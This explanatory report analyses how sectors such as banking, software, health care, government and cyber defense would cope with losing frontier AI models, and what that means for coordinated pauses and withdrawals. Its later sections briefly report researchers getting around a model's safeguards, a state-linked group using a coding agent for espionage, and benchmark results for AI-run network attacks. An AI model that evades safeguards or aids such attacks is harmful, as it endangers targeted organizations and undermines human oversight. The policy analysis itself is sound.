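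## Which sectors could keep working

If an organization's fallback can handle only a tenth of its requests, the organization has to know which services need that capacity and which can run without a model. Banks already make similar plans for computer failures, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) extends those plans to AI. Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, designed the method for financial companies, but other organizations can use it.

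### Rating each use of AI

The organization first lists every model that each important service relies on, including models inside purchased software. It then rates how critical each model is (how badly the service would suffer if the model failed) and how easily the organization could do without it. A use is *substitutable* if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay, *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced form, for example by hand or with fixed rules, and *irreducible* if nothing else can do the job, so the service stops when the model does. Shelby combines the ratings into four tiers.

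| Tier | Use of AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit and redesign the service so that something can replace the model |
| 2 | Critical, but substitutable or degradable | Decide how much disruption is acceptable without the model, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Not critical, but irreducible | Watch for important services that start to rely on it |
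| 4 | Not critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

Companies usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time, such as four hours without payments. A model that gives wrong answers promptly would never exceed that limit. Shelby therefore wants the tolerance to include a level of error at which the company treats the service as failed, even if it is still running.

Suppose a bank uses a model to read identity documents, and the model normally misreads 1% of them. The bank counts the service as failed if the error rate reaches 3%, and an employee checks 200 documents a day. If five or more errors in a day trigger an alarm, the bank will get a false alarm on about 5% of normal days. If the error rate rises to 3%, the check will catch it on the first day 72% of the time and within two days 92% of the time. The bank might accept only a few hours of downtime, but it could need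 two days to notice that the answers are wrong.

Under Shelby's strictest rule, a plan for employees to take over from AI counts as a fallback only if the company still has enough of them, they can do the work without AI, and they practice doing it. Otherwise Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and rates that use of AI as irreducible, regardless of what the company has recorded.

### Three services at a bank

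Shelby applies the method to three invented examples. In the first, a bank's AI assistant answers customers' initial questions. The assistant is critical, but the bank still has a contact center with enough staff to take over, so the use belongs in tier 2. The bank should work out how long the center could cope and rehearse the handover. The main danger is that the assistant works well and the bank cuts the center's staff, which would move the use toward tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should.

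In the second example, a machine-learning model has replaced a set of fixed rules for flagging suspicious payments. If the bank no longer has the old rules, nothing can take over from the model, so it belongs in tier 1. The model could also get worse while appearing to work normally, and let criminal payments through or block legitimate ones. Shelby suggests the bank might keep an updated set of rules in reserve. But a monitoring model doesn't have to be a frontier model, and a bank that runs its own would keep it even if OpenAI and Anthropic both shut down.

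The third bank uses one frontier-model provider for its customer assistant, several internal tools and a program that reads new customers' documents. All of these would fail together, even if losing any one of them might look manageable, so Shelby also rates the provider as a whole.

Shelby acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and that monitoring is much harder for a hosted model, which the provider may change without notice. The paper also reports no trial at a real bank. Its method is still a better guide than counting the companies that use AI, because it distinguishes companies that would be slower without a model from those that would stop operating.

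### What the law requires of financial companies

Shelby's method builds on duties that European and British financial companies already have. The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. Companies must document which business functions rely on computer systems and monitor those systems continuously, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For critical or important functions, they must also have exit strategies in case a supplier fails or the quality of its service declines. On paper, these duties cover silent degradation as well as a shutdown.

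In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a company to identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each and map what each depends on. The company must be able to stay within those tolerances in a "severe but plausible disruption", according to the FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements*. It should also take account of peak demand. A contact center that can answer 10,000 questions a day could replace an AI assistant on an ordinary day, but a third of customers would get no answer on a day with 15,000 questions.

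Companies had until March 31, 2025 to comply with the FCA's operational resilience rules. The FCA's *Operational resilience* says they made good progress and had gained assurance that they could recover important services in time. But most had not yet deployed AI agents, so the assurance may not cover the services they run now.

British regulators also supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Tech Monitor says these suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major problems. Banks remain responsible for their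 own contingency plans.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that first list. A parliamentary committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI providers and the cloud companies by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Designation would give regulators more information about AI companies, but it would not have kept Fable 5 online in June, because a British resilience rule cannot override an American export order.

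The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 resilience stress test, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the scenario as sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. A bank could do well in such a test and still have no plan for losing access to the AI models it uses.

### Would a week without AI stop a company?

In an IBM survey, 81% of executives said that losing an AI supplier for seven days would cause severe or critical disruption, which IBM describes as "effectively halting operations". *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications.

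These answers are weak evidence of what would stop without AI. IBM's respondents were responsible for AI or technology at their companies, so they may see it as more central than their colleagues do. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 91% also said they did not fully understand their organization's dependence on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure, which makes their predictions about losing access unreliable. IBM and Zapier also both sell products that customers worried about this dependence might buy.

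The picture is less alarming when we look at what each sector uses AI for. The assessments below assume that an organization suddenly loses every hosted frontier model for a month but keeps its staff, its other software and any open-weight model it already runs. If only one provider failed, most organizations would do better because they could switch to another.

| Sector | What keeps running | What slows or stops | Verdict | Confidence |
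|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs already written | New features; products that call a model | Keeps working but releases less | High for existing programs, moderate for new ones |
| Finance | Most payments, trading and accounts | Document checks, customer messages, internal software | Keeps working with backlogs | Moderate to high |
| Customer service | Human agents and phone menus | Automated replies | Works in reduced form if the staff are still there | Moderate |
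| Health care | Treatment and most imaging software | Notes, letters and summaries | Keeps treating patients, but fewer or with longer hours | Low to moderate |
| Public administration | Tax and benefit payments | Drafting, translation and document searches | Keeps working slowly | Moderate for civilian offices, low for defense |
| Cyber defense | Firewalls, scanners and human analysts | Finding unknown flaws; sorting alerts | Keeps watch but loses much of its newest capability | Moderate about the direction, low about the size |

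### Software

AI has increased the code that programmers write much more than the software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses GitHub records and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools to study more than 100,000 programmers. It compares each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

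Commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 180% among programmers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The researchers say releases rose less because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

We can use these gains to estimate what programmers would lose without AI. If a group made 100 releases before it had AI and makes 130 with it, losing all AI would take it back to 100. The fall is

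30 ÷ 130 ≈ 23%

If a fallback preserves four-fifths of the gain, the group still makes 124 releases:

6 ÷ 130 ≈ 5%

| Measure | Output with AI, if 100 before | Fall after losing all AI | Fall if a fallback keeps four-fifths of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 280 | 64% | 13% |
| Projects | 150 | 33% | 7% |
| Releases | 130 | 23% | 5% |

A manager who looked only at commits would therefore expect a much worse month than customers would see. A small model on the programmer's own computer can provide autocomplete as a fallback, and autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%. Keeping it but losing the agents would cut releases from 130 to 110, or by 15%.

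A company that can run a strong open-weight model could plausibly keep four-fifths of the gain. The programmers in the study adopted their agents in 2025, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are only about three months behind the best closed ones. A company without the hardware for such a model would fall between the two estimates.

The calculation assumes that taking AI away exactly reverses the effect of adopting it, which is true only if the company has the same staff with the same skills as before. It also applies only to programmers who use AI. If half of a company's programmers use AI and all were equally productive before it was adopted, losing it would reduce total releases by 13%, not 23%.

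The 30% estimate comes from public projects, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. It includes only people who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI. It also averages each person's percentage change. If one programmer goes from one release to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains in commits among less active programmers, so a company's total loss could be smaller than 23%. But coding agents have improved since 2025, which could make the loss larger.

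Staff cuts could make it much larger. The researchers model each stage of production as a combination of the previous stage's output and the work that people add. If the previous stage's output changes by a factor *A*, this stage's output changes by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the previous stage, and *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so the inputs are poor substitutes and *ρ* is −3. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, but halving it cuts output by 39%. The loss is larger than the gain because reviewers have little to do when code is short, while extra code has to wait for them. A company that has replaced half its programmers with agents and then loses the agents could therefore release much less than it did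 before it had AI.

Customers would probably notice little in the first month, because finished programs would keep running, as the Ethereum traders' programs did during outages. They might not miss many of the lost releases either. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but that total use of new apps did not rise. Customers would miss security fixes, however, and products that call a model for every request, such as writing assistants, would stop working unless their makers had prepared another model.

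### Finance

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 companies that answered used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, about two companies, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

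Companies mostly avoid using AI for tasks that would cause immediate harm if interrupted. At most 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or plan to do so within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Most agents help staff make decisions, and the most common are coding and office work agents. If these agents stopped working, analysts would take longer to write reports, but customers could still use their cards.

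Some companies use AI in live operations. DIGIT reports that 46% of companies had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and a month without them would create backlogs. Outside suppliers also increasingly provide the systems that matter most to companies. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that companies rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, and that outside suppliers provided 53% of those. About 4% of all reported systems were therefore both highly important and externally supplied.

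That is a small share, but the number of highly important systems from outside suppliers is probably growing. In 2024 there were fewer highly important systems, and suppliers provided only 35% of them. If the two surveys were fully comparable, the number from suppliers would have risen by more than half, but the regulators warn that different companies answered each time, so this is a rough guide. Some of these systems use specialized models that would keep working if frontier models were withdrawn.

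Preparation should be easiest for companies that use few AI systems. Almost half of the companies reported ten or fewer, so they could rehearse the loss of each one. This would be much harder for the ten heaviest users, which had 43% of all the systems and are the most likely to have overlooked a dependence.

The survey is less informative about small companies. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader government survey from early 2025, which found that only 21% of companies in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The regulators' survey the previous year had found 75%, which suggests that heavy users are much more likely to be in its sample. The sector as a whole may therefore depend on AI less than the 2026 figures imply. These conclusions could also become outdated quickly. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* cites a global survey in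 which autonomous agents were expected to be mainstream in the sector within five years.

### Customer service

Customer service would lose more right away, because each automated conversation needs the model while the customer waits. In the British survey, 16% of companies used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either used them or planned to within a year. The survey covered only financial companies, which may be more cautious than online shops.

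A contact center's realistic fallback is people, menus for simple questions and a promise to call back. The company needs to employ those people already, because it cannot hire and train them in a week. Those who learned the job before AI arrived should manage best. Even newer staff may have learned lasting skills, since the support agents who lost their GPT-3 assistant for a few hours kept their gains.

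A company can lose the staff it would fall back on without dismissing anyone. Suppose 3% of a contact center's agents leave each month and the company doesn't replace them because the assistant is handling more questions. After a year, the center has 69% of its original staff, but its service figures would look normal as long as the assistant worked. If the original staff was just large enough to answer every question, nearly a third would go unanswered on the day the assistant failed.

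How well a company could keep working therefore varies more in this sector than in the others. A bank that has kept a full contact center could run for a month, with long waits on busy days. A shop whose AI assistant answers 80% of messages, like the retailer in the first section, would have to leave most customers waiting.

### Health care

Hospitals use language models mainly for paperwork, such as turning conversations with patients into notes, summarizing records and drafting letters. Doctors can do all of this without AI, but they would have less time for patients.

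A doctor with 400 minutes of appointments can see 20 patients for 20 minutes each if a model writes the notes. If writing notes by hand adds four minutes per patient, the doctor can see only 16, or must work 80 minutes longer. If the doctors kept the same hours, a clinic with ten of them would see about 800 fewer patients in a month of 20 working days. It could protect urgent appointments by postponing routine ones.

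Software that interprets medical images usually relies on specialized models, not frontier models, so much of it would keep working. Losing this software too would be more serious, especially if doctors had lost some skill while using it, as a disputed Polish colonoscopy study suggests can happen.

Unlike many offices, hospitals also prepare to work on paper when their electronic records fail, so staff have some practice working without computers. This makes a complete halt unlikely. Confidence in the verdict is still only low to moderate, because it is based on the kinds of tools hospitals use, not on a count of how many services depend on them. For instance, a hospital that lets a model sort incoming patient messages by urgency would need a nurse to take over at once.

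### Public administration

Most of the evidence on government comes from the February 2026 order against Anthropic. Many US civilian agencies were using Claude, and several replaced it quickly, but only by switching to models from OpenAI or Google. If those models were gone too, the thousands of State Department staff who use StateChat would have to write, summarize and translate for themselves.

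Most government agencies could keep working. Much of their AI use is preparing drafts that an official reads before anything happens. Tax and benefit payments generally run on conventional programs that apply fixed rules, so they should continue. Backlogs would grow in tasks such as answering letters and searching for documents that citizens have requested. Citizens can't switch to a competing agency, so an agency would lose no customers, but it might miss legal deadlines. It would need to decide early which deadlines it can extend.

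Defense and intelligence offices are harder to judge. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. It now uses several models, which helps if one supplier leaves but not if all do. Staff could not realistically take over from a program that reads 5,000 intelligence reports a night, so the office would have to choose which reports people should read.

### Cyber defense

Losing AI would mostly slow down work in the other sectors, but cyber defenders would also face attackers who may still have theirs. A criminal group that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after defenders lose access to their hosted models.

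Shelby cites a joint statement from May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury warned that frontier models already exceed the cyber abilities of a skilled human. In the regulators' survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe over the next one to three years.

Much everyday cyber defense does not need a frontier model. Firewalls, virus scanners and automatic updates would continue to work, and analysts could investigate the most serious alerts by hand. The search for unknown flaws would be the hardest part to replace, which is why security teams protested when they lost Mythos 5 in June. Open-weight models are a weaker substitute for this work than for ordinary programming, judging by Kimi K3's failure in the July test on flaws in Chrome.

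The first weeks might be less damaging than that suggests. After a flaw is found, people still have to fix it, test the repair and install it everywhere. A team with 300 known flaws and the capacity to fix 100 a month has three months of useful work without finding any more. But if attackers use their own models to find flaws that the team doesn't know about, fixing the known ones gives little protection. The June suspension was too short to show how the balance between defenders and attackers would change over several months.

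### What the surveys miss

Surveys can make organizations look safer than they are because respondents can report only the AI they know they have. According to Wraight, only 24% of the British companies reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built. To manage the risk, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If a supplier has added a frontier model to a document tool, customers may not count the tool as AI.

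A count of AI systems also doesn't show whether companies have kept the staff those systems assist. Two insurers might each report one AI system that settles claims. If one still has all 20 employees and the other has cut them to five, only the first could keep the service running at a reduced level without AI. Supervisors would learn more by asking each company to turn the system off for a day and count the claims its staff settle.

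Each company also reports only on its own situation, although many depend on the same suppliers. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that companies reported. Companies may also rely on the same backup workers. Suppose ten banks each have a contract for 200 emergency call-center workers with the same outsourcing company, which has only 500 available. Each bank could pass a rehearsal on its own, but if all ten lost their AI assistants at once, they would get only a quarter of the 2,000 workers they had contracted for.

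Supervisors can find such overlaps more easily than any single company can. The EU's financial supervisors used companies' registers of technology contracts to choose the first critical suppliers under DORA, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The same registers could help show how many banks depend on one AI developer, if the banks know which models their suppliers use.

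## What the evidence implies for coordinated pauses

A coordinated pause is an agreed halt by several developers or states to training, releasing or operating AI models above some level. An insurer that can settle only half its usual claims without AI has an obvious reason to oppose such a pause, though its losses would depend on which of these activities stops. It would keep its current model if developers only stopped training stronger ones, but would lose it if they shut down every frontier model.

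### Four kinds of pause

| Design | What today's users lose | Fallbacks that survive | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt: nobody trains stronger models | Nothing at first; later, improvements they had expected | All | Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 |
| Release halt: developers keep new models to themselves | Nothing already in use | All | Anthropic's pause in general releases in late 2026 |
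| Withdrawal of the newest models | The best model, and work that only it does well | Older models, permitted rivals, open-weight models, rule-based programs, people | The June 2026 suspension; announced retirements |
| Shutdown of all frontier models | Every frontier model | Weaker models, rule-based programs, people | Bans, outages and experiments without AI, none of them close to a full shutdown |

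Anthropic has already tried halting training and releases on its own, and its customers had to wait for new models but kept the existing ones. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models already on sale. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

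A long halt could still hurt users indirectly. Models' knowledge goes out of date, as it had in the State Department's chatbot in March 2026. A release halt could also leave customers without a replacement if a developer retires their current model while its successor is on hold, so an agreement should freeze retirements too.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier developers have more debt relative to their income than most other industries would tolerate, so a halt lasting years might force a developer to raise its prices or close. Investors did not seem to mind a six-week delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, but this is a poor guide to how investors would react to a halt of several years.

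These costs arrive slowly, and organizations can plan for them. Dependence is therefore mainly an objection to withdrawing models or shutting them down.

### What the proposals would stop

Most of the prominent proposals would leave today's models running. The best-known is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

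In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They were asking for the ability to pause, which people can support without agreeing that a pause is needed now.

Amodei wants a slowdown but opposes a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. He proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, these companies would have to do the following:

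- assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally;
- submit models to testers with the power to block both training and release;
- give outside evaluators much the same access as employees;
- wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one;
- stop training or deploying models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days that would restrict only how developers use a new model in their own research, so customers would lose nothing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

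A pause that withholds only the newest AI models might not slow AI progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself. Customers who lose only the newest model are in much the same position as those researchers, since they can usually go back to the previous one too.

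Critics who want more than Amodei proposes also focus on development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models each waited 14 days, the total delay would be at most 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

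One agreement that Lifland suggests as a template is a draft published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Safe existing AI applications could continue. Anyone who owns processors equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors can monitor. A company whose fallback is Kimi K3 running on 64 of its own processors might therefore have to move them to such a facility.

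MIRI researchers also examined how a halt could work in practice in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Governments would have to know where AI chips are and what they are doing. To shut models down as well as stop new training, they would also need a way to restrict inference, the running of trained models. Restricting inference selectively is much harder, because the same chip may answer an accountant's question and, a second later, a hacker's.

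### Two earlier proposals from 2023

Most of these ideas predate the current models. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then study the danger and add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered versions that relied on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law. They warned that competitors who agree to stop work together might break antitrust law. Amodei raised the same concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

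Alaga and Schuett cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But that leaves open the hardest question, which is how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic agreed that researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about whether that justified a withdrawal.

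*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows from cybersecurity incident response to describe a range of measures between doing nothing and removing a model that customers already use. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use or shut the model down. The paper recommends that developers keep control of access to their models and warn customers that such restrictions may happen.

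A restriction short of a full shutdown can still amount to a complete withdrawal for an organization whose work it covers. Anthropic removed capabilities from Fable 5 with filters, restricted Mythos 5 to selected users and finally shut both models down under a government order. The filters left most customers unaffected but made Fable 5 nearly unusable for biologists.

### Would dependence force an early restart?

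If organizations cannot work without a model, they will press the government to restore it before the danger has passed. Users have objected quickly to past withdrawals. More than a hundred security and technology executives protested within two days of the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after ChatGPT users complained. But the two models suspended in June had been on sale for only three days, so the executives' protest had more to do with their plans for the models than with long dependence on them.

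Governments have resisted such pressure when the loss was bearable. Italy's regulator kept its ChatGPT ban for four weeks, until OpenAI had met its main conditions, although programmers' output probably fell by several percent. The Pentagon also completed its move away from Claude despite complaints from its staff, though this took about seven months instead of the six Hegseth had allowed. Persisting was easier because the tool was new in Italy and the Pentagon could switch to other companies' models.

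If all frontier models were shut down, most sectors could probably keep working in reduced form for a month, but a company that had cut staff because it relied on AI could not, and it would have no other supplier to turn to. No case shows how long a government could keep a shutdown in place under those conditions. Pressure to end it would probably grow with the backlog of work, so a shutdown meant to last a year would need much stronger public support than one meant to last a week.

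Some of this pressure is useful, because complaints from users are one of the few ways a government can learn what harm a pause is doing. If a hospital reports that patients are waiting longer for urgent treatment, officials should know about it, even if they decide to continue the pause. They need a channel for such reports that does not favor the companies with the best lobbyists.

### Will customers move to open-weight or foreign models?

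Many organizations would try to switch to open-weight models, the best of which is only about three months behind the closed leader. Switching would help them but complicate a pause. If the United States withdrew its newest models for 90 days, and Chinese developers did not take part and kept to their recent pace, anyone could download a model as strong as the withdrawn ones by around the end of that period. The withdrawal would have delayed widespread access to that capability by a few months at most, and no one could recall the downloaded model.

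The actual delay could be longer. Open-weight developers may learn from the answers of closed models, and a withdrawal would cut off that source. Smaller companies also lack the hardware to run the largest models.

Including Chinese developers would answer most of this objection, which is why Lifland and MIRI want an international agreement and the employees asked for an international effort. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a start, but much less than an agreement to withdraw models.

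A withdrawal can also fail because the older models are too capable. Anthropic found that other models could match the result that had alarmed officials in June. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did little to reduce that particular danger. When old and new models are close in ability, customers can cope with a withdrawal more easily, but it also improves safety less. Before ordering one, a government should check whether the fallback models can do the same harm.

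### Would attackers keep what defenders lose?

In a withdrawal, security teams would lose hosted models, but criminals would keep any open-weight models they had downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times out of ten.

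K3's lower score is little comfort to a poorly defended company. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of getting in at least once. A sample of ten attempts is too small to make the one-in-ten figure precise, and a real company might notice the first attack and block the rest. The British government's cybersecurity agency found in March that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

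Attackers who rent hosted models would lose them too. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The net effect of a withdrawal depends on how many attackers use hosted models and how quickly they could switch to downloaded ones. There are no public figures for either.

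Defenders can also do a great deal without the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers in known AI-run campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. They suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them. A short withdrawal would give those organizations time to catch up on repairs. The objection is stronger for a long withdrawal and for the few teams that look for unknown flaws, so the best answer is to exempt those teams.

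### Who gains from a pause?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to protect a company from competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models could afford but a company making many small, customized models could not.

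The arithmetic behind Sacks's objection is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and 40% from one that earns $50 million. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which exempts most makers of small models. Setting that limit is difficult because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Extending the rules to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

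Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the plan, but as a supporter of regulation. He doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei's September essay lends this criticism some support, because in it he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a pause protects the leading company depends on its design. A training halt tends to preserve the existing order, since nobody can overtake the company with the best model. A release halt does the same for products already on sale. Withdrawing the newest models weakens the leader's position, because it takes the leader's best product off the market and leaves competitors' older ones. In June, Anthropic lost some revenue growth while its rivals kept selling. A company trying to entrench itself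 would be unlikely to ask for such a withdrawal, but it might welcome one that removed a competitor's model. This is a good reason to have somebody other than the developers decide which models are too dangerous.

### What would the idle computers do?

A training halt frees a lot of computing power. For example, a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for training and 40% to serve customers, with 10% in reserve, could serve more than twice as many customers if it stopped training. That would help in an emergency, because the shortage of spare capacity is one of the main weaknesses of plans to switch providers.

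The developer could also use all 50 units to run copies of its current model that do AI research. It would then have better training methods ready when the halt ended, and might recover much of the lost time within weeks. Gould and Bostock's estimates are consistent with this. A halt that limits only the size of training runs may therefore delay AI progress by less time than the halt lasts.

MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning some kinds of AI research and monitoring the chips. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could also see how a company divides its computing power between customers and research. Both approaches are plausible, but neither has been tested in a real halt. An agreement could also require developers to offer part of the freed capacity to customers who have lost another service. That would make the pause easier for those customers and leave less capacity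 for research.

### Do fallbacks make a pause more credible?

Dependence on AI is usually an argument against pausing, but it is also a reason to prepare for a pause. A government is unlikely to order a shutdown that would close hospitals or stop payments, and developers know this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that people who hand decisions to AI can still reverse the arrangement if they keep the power to decide and have something to replace the AI with.

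A simple calculation shows why fallbacks matter. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if it stays online, *H* the harm from that disaster and *C* the cost of withdrawing the model. If withdrawal would prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion. If a withdrawal costs unprepared organizations $20 billion, the government should act only when *p* exceeds 20%. If good fallbacks reduce that cost to $5 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Officials could then act on a serious warning while it was still uncertain.

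A government that can withdraw models with little disruption may do so more often, including on weak evidence. By Anthropic's account, the June order rested on weak evidence. Companies might then see each successful drill as making another order more likely. Rules about evidence and appeals therefore become more important as fallbacks improve.

Some fallbacks also make certain pauses harder to enforce. For a customer, the safest substitute for a hosted model is an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody else can switch it off. A government trying to stop every model above some level would want to be able to switch off those models too. If thousands of organizations keep powerful open-weight models in reserve, withdrawing the newest hosted models becomes easier, but a full shutdown becomes almost impossible to enforce. Trained staff, rule-based programs and weaker models below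 the agreed limit don't have this drawback, so a government that wants to keep the option of a shutdown should encourage them first.

No study has tested whether prepared organizations make governments more willing to pause. The argument that they do is based on reasoning about incentives, though the Pentagon case is consistent with it. Hegseth gave staff six months to stop using Claude when they had no replacement on the classified networks. Several civilian agencies that had other models available stopped within days.

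### A 90-day withdrawal, step by step

Imagine that testers find a way to make the two most capable models carry out serious cyberattacks. The developers and several governments agree to withdraw both models for 90 days while the developers repair the safeguards. The testers have checked that older models cannot do the same damage, so those stay online.

The June suspension shows that a provider can withdraw models within hours and that many customers can use older ones instead. Nobody has tried the schedule below, and its numbers are a matter of judgment.

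| Day | What changes | What customers should do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | Developers announce the withdrawal, block the dangerous functions and accept no new customers | Test the older model; apply for an exemption |
| 1 to 7 | Customers get half their usual volume | Move routine work first |
| 8 to 75 | Only exempt services keep access | Run on fallbacks; report serious harm |
| 76 to 90 | If the repairs pass, access returns in steps | Retest the model before relying on it |

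#### Notice

Civilian agencies replaced Claude within days, so two weeks should be enough to move a chatbot or coding assistant to an older model. Complex systems like the Pentagon's Maven need more time than that, so they require either an exemption or a fallback that the organization has already approved.

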